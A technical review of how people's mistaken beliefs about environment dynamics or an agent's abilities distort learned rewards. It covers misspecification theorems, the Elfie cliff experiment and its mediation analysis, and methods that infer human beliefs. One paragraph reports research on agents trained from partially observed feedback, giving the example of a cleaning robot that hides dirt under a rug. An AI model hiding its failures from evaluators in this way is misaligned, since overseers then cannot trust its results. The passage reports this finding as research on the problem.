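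Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not reveal what a person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The "habit" explanation is hardly longer than that, whereas a realistic one also has to describe how people go wrong. Simplicity also can't determine whether the person wants something or its opposite, since reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise instead of maximise adds almost nothing to the program. This part of the argument is not a full proof, because it depends on using a "reasonable" programming language and the claim that realistic explanations are longer is informal.

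They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or how they err, which observation cannot supply. Humans presumably share some, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Marklund and Van Roy's two axioms and the matched-dynamics assumption are examples. Theoretical results seem to conflict on how far such an assumption can be from the truth before the learned reward becomes useless.

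### Any error in the dynamics can be too much

Assuming unlimited data, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* which errors a learner can tolerate when it infers a reward from someone's policy. A learner that uses the reward-rational formula can be wrong about β, the person's reliability, and still rank all policies correctly. It will also find the optimal policy if the person's most frequent action in every state really is the best one. A false belief therefore does no harm in the original environment until it changes the person's most frequent action. In the choice between the two plans, that happens when the believed risk reaches about 1.9 per cent per tile.

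But this depends on the person's true goal, which the learner doesn't know. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner assumes dynamics that differ at all from those the person plans with, the learned reward isn't guaranteed to have the right optimal policies. They supposed at the time that nearly correct dynamics would give nearly correct policies.

Their next paper shows that this isn't guaranteed either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. The theorem has three conditions:

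- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The reward for a step may depend on where the step leads, as it does when a slip costs 100.
- The person's behaviour depends only on the average reward of each action, so changing the rewards for its possible outcomes makes no difference if the average stays the same.

The last condition holds for people who act optimally and for those who follow the reward-rational or maximum-entropy formula. Under these conditions, if the learner's dynamics differ from the person's for even one action in one state, no learner can guarantee an error below 0.5.

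The edge tiles show why. Suppose the person believes in a 1 per cent risk of falling and the ground is firm. Compare the true reward with an alternative:

| | Safe step onto an edge tile | Fall | Average at a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| true reward | −1 | −100 | −1.99 |
| alternative | +10 | −1,189 | −1.99 |

The person would behave exactly the same under both reward functions, so the learner can't tell them apart. But on firm ground nobody falls, so the alternative gives the agent a reward of 10 for every step along the edge, and the agent would walk up and down there forever. If the person's error were smaller, the reward for a fall would have to be more extreme to have the same effect. For a believed risk of only 0.1 per cent, it would be −11,089.

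Skalse and Abate get the figure of 0.5 from pairs of rewards that produce the same behaviour but rank policies in nearly opposite ways. They can find such a pair for any error in the assumed dynamics, and whatever reward the learner returns must be a distance of about 0.5 or more from one of the two.

### Conditions under which small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also begin with a negative result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they reach a more hopeful conclusion. If actions are continuous, then for any set of demonstrations there is a possible demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the learner's model but still causes a very large error in the learned reward. This demonstrator is highly contrived, because the deviations occur at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

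Their positive result concerns a reward function with adjustable parameters θ, such as the penalty for an edge tile. If θ* stands for the true values and θ̃ for the learner's estimate, then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2 / c) × D

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the states the person visits. It measures how badly the learner's model would predict the person's actions given the true reward. The theorem requires that exactly one value of θ fits the person's behaviour best. It also requires *strong log-concavity*, which means that as θ varies, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c.

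The learner picks the θ that fits best under its slightly wrong model, and the true θ* fits worse than that by at most D on average. The bound follows because the curve of fit against θ bends downwards, so any value that fits almost as well as the best one must be close to it.

For false beliefs about the dynamics, Hong and colleagues prove that

D ≤ 2 |A| R Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, and Δ is the largest gap between the believed and assumed dynamics, summed over the possible next states. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 800Δ. Misjudging the risk of a fall by one percentage point makes Δ equal to 0.02, so D could be as high as 16. Because the theorem bounds the squared error, making the dynamics a hundred times more accurate reduces the guaranteed error only tenfold. The theorem is more useful as a guarantee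 that improving the model will eventually reduce the error than as an estimate of how large the error will be.

The constant c can also be so small that the bound is useless. If the penalty in the choice between the two plans can be anywhere from 0 to 10, c is about 0.00000045, because at a penalty of 10 the choice is almost certain and the curve is nearly flat. For the person who believes the risk is 1 in 3, D is about 4, so the bound guarantees only that the squared error is below 18 million, although the range of penalties already limits it to 100.

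Strong log-concavity does not always hold either. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3 × 3 grid in which going up is the best move for low and high values of the parameter, but not for values in between.

They first tested the theory on simulated people. In three grid worlds, each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in the wrong direction, and the demonstrator underestimated this chance. The learner had to infer one number, the reward for reaching the goal. In Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad, the demonstrator misjudged how strongly the engines push, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. In both cases the error in the reward grew steadily with D.

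The researchers then collected Lunar Lander trajectories from 10 colleagues at Berkeley and trained a policy to imitate them. These players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner modelled the players as a mixture of the imitation policy and a nearly optimal one. It inferred the landing pad's position more accurately as the imitation policy's share increased.

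This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. There was again only one number to learn, and the model improved by moving directly towards the players' actual behaviour. In practice, an attempt to improve a model might correct only one of people's mistakes.

### What reconciles the results

The two sets of theorems are consistent because they cover different reward functions. Skalse and Abate allow any reward for any transition, so there is always a pair like the one in the table above. Hong and colleagues' conditions exclude such pairs. If two values of θ produced the same behaviour, strong log-concavity would require every action to be more likely at the value halfway between them, so the probabilities there would add up to more than 1.

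In the table of inferred penalties, the error was roughly proportional to the person's mistake when the edge penalty was the only unknown. When the reward for a fall was also unknown, a 1 per cent mistake was enough to leave the learner unable to tell whether walking along the edge was bad or very good.

The papers also measure error differently. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the distance between parameters can be misleading. A tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders, while doubling a reward can move it far without changing the ranking. They add that real problems seldom have a single best-fitting reward, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity usually holds.

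In the same paper, Skalse and Abate consider whether restricting the possible rewards would solve the problem. Knowing only that extreme rewards are unlikely to be the true one, or only that the learning algorithm tends to avoid them, doesn't help much. Restricting both the true reward and the rewards the algorithm can learn can help. For example, their proof no longer applies if rewards may depend on the state and action but not on the outcome.

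This doesn't make the learner safe, though, because the true reward has to belong to the restricted class, and other ambiguities remain even when it does. Suppose slipping is the only way into the hole, and the agent spends one step lying there, with a reward of −100, before the attempt ends. The reward then depends only on the state and action. But someone who believes the risk of slipping is 1 per cent would behave the same way if the reward were +10 for each edge step and −1,200 for lying in the hole. This is the reward shaping described earlier, calculated with the dynamics the person believes in instead of the true ones.

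So a designer who knows the form of the reward and needs to learn only one or two numbers can probably tolerate a slightly wrong picture of what people believe. A neural network that can give any reward to any situation has no such guarantee. It may still do well, because Skalse and Abate's theorem shows only that a large error is possible. They ran no experiments to test how common large errors are.

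The two groups agree that a learned reward doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a new environment. Hong and colleagues give no bound on an agent's performance there, because in some environments a small error in the reward would cause a large loss. Skalse and Abate prove that even a learner with a perfect model of the person can't guarantee good behaviour once the dynamics change.

### A known mistake can be informative

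A person's false belief about the environment distorts the learned reward only if the learner fails to account for it. If the learner knows about the belief, the person's choices can reveal more about their reward function than the choices of someone whose beliefs are correct.

Suppose the learner has to infer how bad a fall is. Someone who knows the ground is firm will reveal nothing about this, like the demonstrators on the dry grid. Someone who believes there is a 1 in 3 risk of falling will choose the long plan only if the reward for a fall is below −0.8. If the learner has the right model of this person's beliefs, it can infer from their choice of the long plan that they want to avoid falling. If its model assumes they believe the ground is firm, it will wrongly infer that they dislike edges.

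In *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found the same pattern across a range of simulated biases. They represented each bias as a change to the equations that define the value of a state or action. When the learner had the correct model of the bias, it could infer the reward more accurately than from a perfectly rational person. When it modelled a biased person as merely unreliable, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour altogether. In these simulations the learner was given the exact bias, which is much harder to identify in a real person.

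### When people see too little or the learner's model is wrong

People can also misjudge behaviour because they see only part of it, even if they understand the environment perfectly. If a cleaning robot pushes dirt under a rug and the camera shows only the clean floor, a person may rate it as highly as a robot that removed the dirt. Lang and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assuming that people compare clips using their best guess about what they can't see. Training on such comparisons can produce agents that hide their failures, or that waste effort making good work visible. If the learning algorithm accounts for what people can and can't see, it can sometimes recover the true reward, but in other cases several rewards fit the comparisons equally well.

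The error may instead be in the learner's model of the environment. Suppose the ground is icy and the person knows it, but the learner's model treats it as firm. The learner will infer the same false penalty for edges as before, although the person has made no mistake. If the person also believes the ground is firm, the learner has no reason to infer a penalty. The agent will still fall, but because it plans with the wrong dynamics, not because it has the wrong goal.

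Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a learner that can't observe the state directly. It has to estimate the state at each step from what it has observed so far, using a model of the environment that it has itself learned from data. It then fits a reward to people's comparisons using these estimates. They prove a bound on the error in the reward that has three parts:

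- a sampling error, which shrinks as people make more comparisons;
- an error from the inexact model, which more comparisons do not remove;
- an error from the extra term that keeps the fitting procedure stable.

The danger is that mistakes in the estimated state build up over time, since each estimate is based on the last. Zolnouri and Cayci show that the build-up is limited if

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

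Here κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the same action is taken in different states, and κ_Φ measures how much the possible observations overlap. Both range from 0 to 1. If κ_P is 0.8 and κ_Φ is 0.5, then α is 0.5, and the bound on the expected error never exceeds twice what a single step can add. The condition is easier to meet in environments where randomness soon wipes out the effects of earlier states. It fails on a grid where every move succeeds, because the same move from two different squares can lead to next states that don't overlap. κ_P is then 0 and α is at least 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

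## Experiments on whether beliefs change people's feedback

Two randomised experiments have tested whether people's beliefs change the feedback they give. One changed what people believed about the ground an agent would walk on, and the other changed what they believed about the agent's abilities.

### Two descriptions of the same cliff

Shaheen and colleagues describe their study as the first comprehensive empirical investigation of whether people's beliefs change their feedback, although Gong and Zhang's 2020 work on mistaken beliefs had included a user study. Shaheen and colleagues asked 211 people to help an elf called Elfie plan a walk to a cookie without falling off a cliff. They used 20 maps, each a 6 × 12 grid with between 12 and 25 holes. For each map, they calculated the best route on firm ground, which ran fairly directly past the holes, and the best route on slippery ground, which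 went a long way round.

The researchers had to change people's beliefs without changing their goal, so they gave everyone the same goal throughout. At the start, participants saw pictures of dry grass and of ice, and a random draw decided which their own maps would show. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on a plan along the cliff edge and on a plan away from it, and drew some routes themselves. These ratings and routes recorded each person's beliefs and habits before the main manipulation.

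A second random draw decided which message came next. One message told people to relax because the ground was stable and the edges were completely safe. The other told them to be careful because the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. The researchers worded both as descriptions of the ground and recommended no route, so that people would be less likely simply to do as they were told. Participants then rated the edge plan again and played three games in random order, with five scored rounds of each:

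- In the *comparison* game, they chose between two routes, one typical of firm ground and one typical of slippery ground.
- In the *correction* game, they dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- In the *intervention* game, they placed up to five obstacles. Elfie kept her plan up to the obstacle and planned a new route from there.

To put the three kinds of feedback on one scale, the researchers used dynamic time warping, which measures how far apart two paths are even if one has more steps than the other. Each person's score in a game was

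(distance from firm-ground routes + 125 − distance from slippery-ground routes) / 2

The number 125 is the distance between a straight path and one that follows the edge of the map. Someone whose routes are 30 from the firm-ground routes and 95 from the slippery-ground routes scores 30, and someone with those distances reversed scores 95. A high score therefore means cautious feedback. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that one unit is one standard deviation.

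### How mediation analysis works

People were randomly assigned which message they read, so if the two groups give different feedback, the message caused the difference. Shaheen and colleagues also wanted to know whether the message worked by changing what people believed. *Mediation analysis* is meant to answer this kind of question by splitting an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the *mediator*, and a part that does not.

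*Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid* (Simonsohn, 2022) explains the method with the example of a calculus course in which randomly chosen students take a weekly quiz. The quizzes raise exam grades, perhaps because they make students study more. Suppose the quizzes add 5 hours of study and each hour adds 1 point to the grade. The *indirect effect*, through studying, is then 5 × 1 = 5 points. If the quizzes raise grades by 7 points in total, the remaining 2 points are the *direct effect*, which might come from practice at answering questions.

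In the Elfie experiment, the mediator is perceived risk, the second rating of the edge plan. The analysis fits two equations:

perceived risk = a × message + …

feedback = b × perceived risk + c′ × message + …

The dots stand for the control variables, including the ratings and routes from before the message. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a total effect of ab + c′, where ab is the indirect effect and c′ is the direct effect. *SEM-Based Methods to Form Confidence Intervals for Indirect Effect* shows this for the standard case.

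Shaheen and colleagues fitted the equations separately for people with grass maps and people with ice maps. The figures below are in standard deviations and give the effect of the safe message relative to the danger message, except for b, which is the effect of perceived risk. The last row is the sum of the two effects.

| | Grass maps | Ice maps |
|---|---|---|
| a, message on perceived risk | −1.326 | −0.918 |
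| b, perceived risk on feedback | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| ab, indirect effect | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for ab | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| c′, direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |
| total effect | −1.07 | −0.99 |

On grass, the safe message lowered perceived risk by 1.3 standard deviations. People who perceived one standard deviation more risk gave feedback 0.45 standard deviations more cautious. The researchers found the interval for the indirect effect by drawing 20,000 pairs of plausible values for a and b, multiplying each pair and taking the range that held the middle 95 per cent of the products. Neither interval includes zero.

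The message shifted feedback by about one standard deviation on both kinds of map, which is a large effect. Perceived risk, as people rated it, accounts for 56 per cent of the effect on grass and 33 per cent on ice. The remainder, the message's direct effect, was also statistically significant on both.

Shaheen and colleagues conclude that the indirect effect does not depend on what the ground looks like, because the difference between the indirect effects on grass and on ice is −0.267, with an interval from −0.641 to 0.102 that includes zero. But the interval also includes large differences. If the average effect is the −0.46 they report, a difference of −0.641 would mean an indirect effect of about −0.78 on grass and only −0.14 on ice.

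### A belief that nobody assigned at random

Because the messages were assigned at random, we can conclude that they changed both how risky people thought the edge was and the feedback people gave. Showing that the change in perceived risk caused the change in feedback is harder. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* points out that randomising a treatment (here, the messages) does not randomise the mediator (here, perceived risk), because each person's mediator score is a response to the treatment.

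A cautious person may both rate the edge as riskier and choose long routes, whatever they believe about the ground. If two people rate the edge plan's risk as 4 out of 5, and only one has just read that the ground is safe, that person is probably the more cautious, because they stayed worried despite the reassurance. They will therefore tend to choose longer routes. Simonsohn explains that the second equation then usually overestimates b and underestimates the direct effect, so the mediator seems to matter more than it does. In his simulated example, the mediator appears to carry all of an effect when it actually carries none.

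Controlling for the earlier ratings and routes reduces this bias, because a habitually cautious person would probably have shown that caution before reading the message. It removes the bias only if those few answers capture everything relevant about the person. A single rating from 1 to 5 is also a rough measure of what someone believes, and random error in it probably biases the estimates in the opposite direction, making b too small and the direct effect too large. The true share of the effect that passes through belief could therefore be higher or lower than estimated.

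The direct effect has several possible explanations. People may have formed beliefs that a rating of slipping does not capture, such as where on the edge Elfie would slip. Some may have guessed what the experimenters wanted despite the neutral wording. The messages may also have changed how much people minded a fall, since one opened with a warning in capital letters and the other with "Relax". That would change the goal, which the experiment was meant to hold fixed.

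*Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) concludes that answering questions about mediators takes a programme of experiments designed for that purpose. Here, a follow-up could change the same belief without a message, for example by letting people try a few tiles themselves. If feedback shifted in the same way, the shift would be hard to attribute to obedience or the tone of the message.

### Plans that nobody carried out

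Shaheen and colleagues never showed participants Elfie carrying out a plan, because watching her slip or cross safely would have changed participants' beliefs halfway through the experiment. But this design also makes an effect of beliefs easier to find than it would be with clips. A route drawn on a map doesn't show whether the robot fell, as a clip would, so even a judge who would score a clip by its partial return has to make a prediction.

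The trial is therefore strong evidence about feedback on plans and weaker evidence about comparisons of recorded behaviour, which most of the deep learning methods use. When people compare recordings, their beliefs matter only to the extent that they look ahead, as they did when they judged the delivery van.

No one in the trial had a false belief in the strict sense either. Elfie never walked, so there were no true dynamics for the messages to misrepresent, and participants had no reason to doubt the latest information. The experiment shows that people's feedback changes with their beliefs about the dynamics. It is reasonable to infer that this also holds for false beliefs, because people act on a false belief as they would on a true one until something corrects it.

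Shaheen and colleagues doubt that seeing the agent in action would always correct a person's mistaken belief. Someone who fears the edge may keep stopping the agent before it gets there, and so never see that the ground is firm. They also cite research on risk perception suggesting that people often keep such beliefs despite contrary evidence.

The messages described the edges as either completely safe or extremely slippery. People's misconceptions about a real robot or car are likely to be subtler, so their effect on feedback may be smaller. They could still matter, because in the earlier choice between a short and a long plan, believing that each tile carried a risk of about 2 per cent was enough to reverse the decision.

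The participants were also much alike. About 97 per cent had ties to Arizona State University, 81 per cent were undergraduates, and their average age was 20. Two thirds came from university participant pools and received course credit, and the rest received $5. Most knew little about AI. Paid annotators with weeks of practice on a task might have beliefs too firm for a short message to shift. The narrow sample is more reason to doubt the size of the effect than its direction, since people of any age have some reason to avoid a cliff edge they think is slippery.

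### Whether the kind of feedback matters

Shaheen and colleagues also report that the effect is consistent across comparisons, corrections and interventions. If so, a designer could not avoid the problem by asking for a different kind of feedback. They tested for *interactions*, meaning differences between the three games in how strongly feedback depended on perceived risk or on the message. None was statistically significant, with p-values of at least 0.428 on grass and 0.120 on ice. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

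This is weak evidence that the games are alike. *Interaction effect*, a guide to analysing such data, warns that a p-value above 0.05 does not show that there is no difference. An experiment that is too small, or whose measurements are too noisy, can miss a real difference.

Interactions are especially easy to miss. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) shows why, using a simple experiment with separate groups. The standard error is twice as large for an interaction as for a main effect. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction takes 4² = 16 times as many people. The exact factor does not apply to the Elfie experiment, because everyone played all three games, and comparing people with themselves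 removes some of the noise. But an experiment large enough to detect an effect may still be far too small to show that the effect is the same everywhere.

Showing that two effects are alike takes a different test. The researcher first decides the largest difference that would not matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and the Responsible Use of Generative AI*, a 2026 study of university students in Peru, did this for two interactions that were not significant, with a limit of 0.10 in either direction. The interval for the first ran from −0.063 to 0.023, within the limits, so the researchers could call it equivalent to zero. The interval for the second ran from −0.010 to 0.102, just past the upper limit, so they claimed only that they had detected no interaction.

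For the three games, Shaheen and colleagues report p-values without estimates or intervals, so it is unclear how large the difference between the games might be. Their result shows that the influence of beliefs is not obviously limited to one kind of feedback, but a designer might still gain something by switching to another kind.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

People's feedback can also depend on what they think of the agent. In an experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), the paper that introduced COACH, participants trained a virtual dog and rated each of its steps. The researchers scripted the dog to behave badly, passably or well in the first two episodes, then looked at how people rated the first step of the third. Whether people praised or criticised that step depended on how well the dog had behaved earlier.

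*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, by Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, proposes a choice model based on what the judge believes the particular agent can do. Models based on regret instead assume a perfect agent.

The dry grid from the first section shows the difference. Suppose the judge knows that the ground is firm but thinks the agent will blunder into the hole one time in ten whenever it stands on the ledge. The ledge is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and the short way, going right from the start, is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. The top row is still worth 4.58. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this judge picks the short way about once in 650 comparisons. A judge who has the same preferences and agrees about the dynamics, but expects perfect play, values the short way at 8 and picks it 97 per cent of the time.

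A judge's mistaken belief about an agent's ability can look just like a mistaken belief about the dynamics, since an agent may fall because it is clumsy or because the ground is icy. Unlike the dynamics, ability changes during training, so a judge who was right about the agent in the first hour may be wrong about it by the tenth.

Dandekar and colleagues therefore ask what judges should believe. Expecting perfection can lead to a worse policy, even though the aim is to train a good agent. If the agent will still be clumsy when training ends, labels that assume perfection will send it along the ledge, and it will earn a return of −1.9 instead of 4.58. The paper proves a bound on how much worse the learned policy can be because the judge's beliefs differ from an ideal set.

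A textbook argument shows how such a bound can work. Suppose the judge misjudges the value of every action by at most e, and the learner always takes the action the judge values most. The judge may overrate the chosen action by e and underrate the best one by e, so each choice costs at most 2e, and the whole attempt costs at most

2e / (1 − γ)

This simple version of the bound requires that the error stay within e in every state, that the comparisons reveal exactly which action the judge values most, and that the learner follow that judgement. Even then, the bound can be very loose. The judge who expects perfection from the clumsy agent values the ledge at 10 instead of −1, so e is 11 and the bound is 220, while the actual loss is about 6.5.

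Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid world, where they varied the noise in the agent's behaviour and the noise that the simulated judge expected. When the agent had no noise and the judge expected none, the average return was 7.92. They found that it was often a mistake for the judge to assume that a noisy agent was perfect. In some cases, however, a mismatched belief gave better results than one that matched the agent's ability.

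Some exceptions are expected because a wrong belief about ability, like one about the dynamics, matters only when it changes which action looks best. In the dry grid, a judge who thinks the agent falls 5 per cent of the time when the true figure is 10 will still prefer the top row. The judge switches to the ledge only when the believed figure drops below about 3.5 per cent. This explains why a wrong belief can do as well as a correct one, but not why it would do better, which could be due to chance or to labels that happened to be easier to learn from.

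### The driving study

The researchers chose the simulated judges' beliefs. To test whether real people's beliefs about an agent affect their answers, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people for a study about driving. They primed one group to think of the agent as a safe driver and another to think of it as unsafe, and left a control group unprimed. They analysed 138 of the participants, keeping only answers that people were highly confident about.

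The safe and unsafe groups differed significantly in their preferences (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed detectably from the control group. The study suggests that priming people in opposite directions can make their answers differ. It does not show which priming caused the difference or what unprimed people believe about the agent. This gap matters in practice because annotators in ordinary projects are unprimed, like the control group.

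The filter is a more serious concern. There is a good reason to use one, because someone who has no view of a pair of clips will guess, and guesses hide any effect that beliefs have on real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of the answers researchers collect are not preferences. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from two data sets, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

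A result that large also shows how much can depend on who is left out. In the driving study, people stated their confidence in answers they gave after the priming, so the priming may have affected who passed the filter. This could make the groups' results differ even if the priming changed nobody's preference. For example, 60 out of 100 people in each group might prefer the first clip. If safe priming makes those 60 more confident, perhaps 45 of them pass, along with 20 of the other 40. If unsafe priming makes the other 40 more confident, perhaps 30 of them pass, along with 30 of the 60. Among confident answers, 69 per cent would then favour the first clip in the safe group and 50 per cent in the unsafe group.

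Nothing suggests that this happened, but random assignment cannot rule it out once the analysis drops nearly half the participants. Including every answer in the comparison, or filtering on something measured before the priming, would avoid the problem.

### From feedback to a learned reward

The experiments show that what people hear about an environment can greatly change their feedback, and that what they hear about an agent may change it slightly. The first finding is much better supported because the effect is large and does not depend on a filter applied after the manipulation.

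Neither group of researchers fitted a reward to the participants' feedback or trained an agent on it, so it is still unknown how much real people's mistakes would harm a trained agent's performance. Researchers would have to choose a learning algorithm and run it to find out what penalty for edge tiles, or how much lost return, results from a shift of one standard deviation towards longer routes. The same feedback could produce an agent that refuses to go near a hole or one that takes a slightly longer path.

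Some of this work could start from the anonymised results that Shaheen and colleagues have published. Someone could fit one reward function to feedback from people who read the danger message and another to feedback from people who read the safe message, assuming firm ground in both cases. Training an agent on each would show how much the danger message lowers the agent's return.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) makes a measurement of this kind with a real robot arm. The robot asked participants for demonstrations in one of three ways: with no further information, after acting out what it had learned so far, or with an explanation of what it was unsure about. The researchers fitted a maximum-entropy reward to each person's demonstrations, together with a fixed initial set, and used the true reward to score the trajectories selected by the fitted one. They varied how the robot asked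 for help, not what people believed about the dynamics. Giving participants a known false belief about how the arm moves, then scoring the learned rewards in the same way, would directly measure how much that belief harms the learned reward.

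## Methods that allow for mistaken beliefs

A designer who suspects that people misunderstand the environment can estimate their beliefs and correct for them when fitting the reward. The designer can also change what people believe, or the question they answer, so that the mistake does not affect the data.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

Take the treasure grid again, a row of seven squares with the treasure in square 7. The robot stands in square 2, and the person at the controls presses left. A learner that knows the person wants the treasure can tell that they probably misunderstand something. They may think the grid wraps around, or they may have the two buttons mixed up. Moving the treasure to square 1 separates these explanations. By the reward-rational formula with β = 1, the probability of pressing left from square 2 is:

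| What the person believes | Treasure in square 7 | Treasure in square 1 |
|---|---|---|
| there is a wall on the left (true) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| the grid wraps around | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| the left button moves the robot right, and vice versa | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built a learning method on this idea. Their method takes the rewards of several training tasks as given and fits the person's believed dynamics, P̂, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning takes the dynamics as given and fits the reward. It can't learn P̂ just by recording what happened after each action, because the person acted on what they expected to happen.

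The method assumes that people follow the maximum-entropy formula under their own beliefs. Each training task i has a known reward Rᵢ, and a network estimates the soft action values Qᵢ that guide the person in that task. If the person plans with P̂, this error is zero for every state and action:

δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)]

Training adjusts the action values and P̂ together to minimise

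−Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

The first sum runs over the actions people took and fits the action values so that those actions are likely. The second keeps those values consistent with one set of believed dynamics, which all the tasks share, and ρ sets how strictly. Reddy and colleagues call this method *inverse soft Q-learning*.

A single training task is not enough, because the learner could explain every choice by supposing that the person expects each chosen action to lead straight to the goal. More tasks make that explanation harder to support. The researchers also tried assuming that the person expects each action to do what some action really does, as when someone mixes up the buttons. In a simulated 7 × 7 grid, this assumption made the estimates more accurate when the mix-up was the same everywhere, but its effect varied when the mix-up differed from square to square. The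 assumption would rule out the belief that the treasure grid wraps around, because no real move leads from square 1 to square 7.

On a new task with an unknown goal, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses P̂ instead of the true dynamics. In simulations with mixed-up buttons, the standard algorithm failed to learn accurate rewards, but the version using P̂ succeeded.

### Lunar Lander players

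Reddy and colleagues tested the method on people by using the learned beliefs to help them play Lunar Lander. Each time a player presses a button, the program predicts where the player expects the spacecraft to go. It then carries out the action whose real effect comes closest to that expectation.

Twelve people each made 45 attempts with this help and 45 without, in varying order, with nine possible landing sites. The dynamics of a slower game best explained their unassisted play, which fits the researchers' impression that players underestimated gravity. With help, players had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

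This shows that the estimate was useful, but it is weaker evidence that players believed the game was slow. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might make landing easier whatever a player believes, and no group played with an equal slowdown from another source. Players with slow reactions might also look as if they were planning for a slower game. The researchers suggest that people who know the real dynamics may plan with a simplified version to save effort. Which explanation is correct matters little for learning rewards as long as the same errors recur on the new task, but the researchers did not learn rewards from the players.

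### Inferring goals and beliefs together

Designers can't always set tasks with known goals, so some methods infer the goal and the beliefs from the same feedback. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) gave the believed and true dynamics separate parameters, but its experiments set the two equal and dealt instead with the learner's ignorance of the dynamics. On a grid made from a satellite photograph, moves succeeded 80 per cent of the time on open ground and 30 per cent in forest. The learner had to infer both these odds and the traveller's goal from the routes taken. A detour round the forest is evidence that forest is hard to cross, even if nobody enters it.

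Reddy and colleagues adapted this method to allow for false beliefs. The adapted version did better than random but much worse than their own method, which had the advantage of training tasks with known goals.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, infer both from ratings of a robot's behaviour. They assume that the person works out how the robot ought to act, given the person's goal and believed dynamics, and then rates a clip by how well it matches. For a clip of n steps, the expected rating is

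top rating × (π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ))^(1/n)

Here π is the policy the person has in mind. If the top rating is 5 and π gives the two actions in a clip probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the expected rating is 5 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 3.

The unknowns are the weights of the reward's features and, for every action in every state, the probabilities of the next states. On a 7 × 7 grid with four actions, that means 196 separate sets of probabilities. Calculating exactly how plausible each combination is would be too hard, so Gong and Zhang use *variational inference*. They choose a simple family of distributions q, Gaussian for the weights w and Dirichlet for the probabilities Θ, and search it for the one closest to the exact answer by maximising

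E[log p(ratings, clips, w, Θ) − log q(w, Θ)]

The first term favours values that explain the ratings and are plausible in advance. The second keeps q from becoming more certain than the data justify.

The test used a simulated person who had "up" and "down" reversed. If such a person wants the robot to reach the top right corner, they will give high ratings for moving down, just like someone who knows the controls and wants the bottom right corner. If only the goal matters, the best moves for these two people differ only in the top and bottom rows. A learner that assumes correct beliefs will therefore tend to infer the opposite goal, and the two methods that assumed the true dynamics did so. The table shows how far each estimate was from the truth, for this person and for one who had all four directions wrong.

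| Method | Reward error, up and down reversed | Belief error, up and down reversed | Reward error, all directions wrong | Belief error, all directions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang | 12.2 | 0.06 | 12.6 | 0.08 |
| Herman and colleagues, adapted to ratings | 16.4 | 0.38 | 17.6 | 0.57 |
| Gong and Zhang, assuming true dynamics | 26.7 | 0.56 | 24.0 | 0.91 |
| maximum entropy, assuming true dynamics | 23.3 | 0.56 | 28.0 | 0.91 |

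Estimating the beliefs roughly halved the error in the learned reward. However, the simulated person's goal and beliefs had the form the method assumes, and those of real people may not.

### What makes joint inference possible

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from their mistakes. Gong and Zhang reply that the proof applies when the planner is unknown. They assume a planner that finds a nearly optimal policy for the person's goal and beliefs, so the learner only has to infer that goal and those beliefs.

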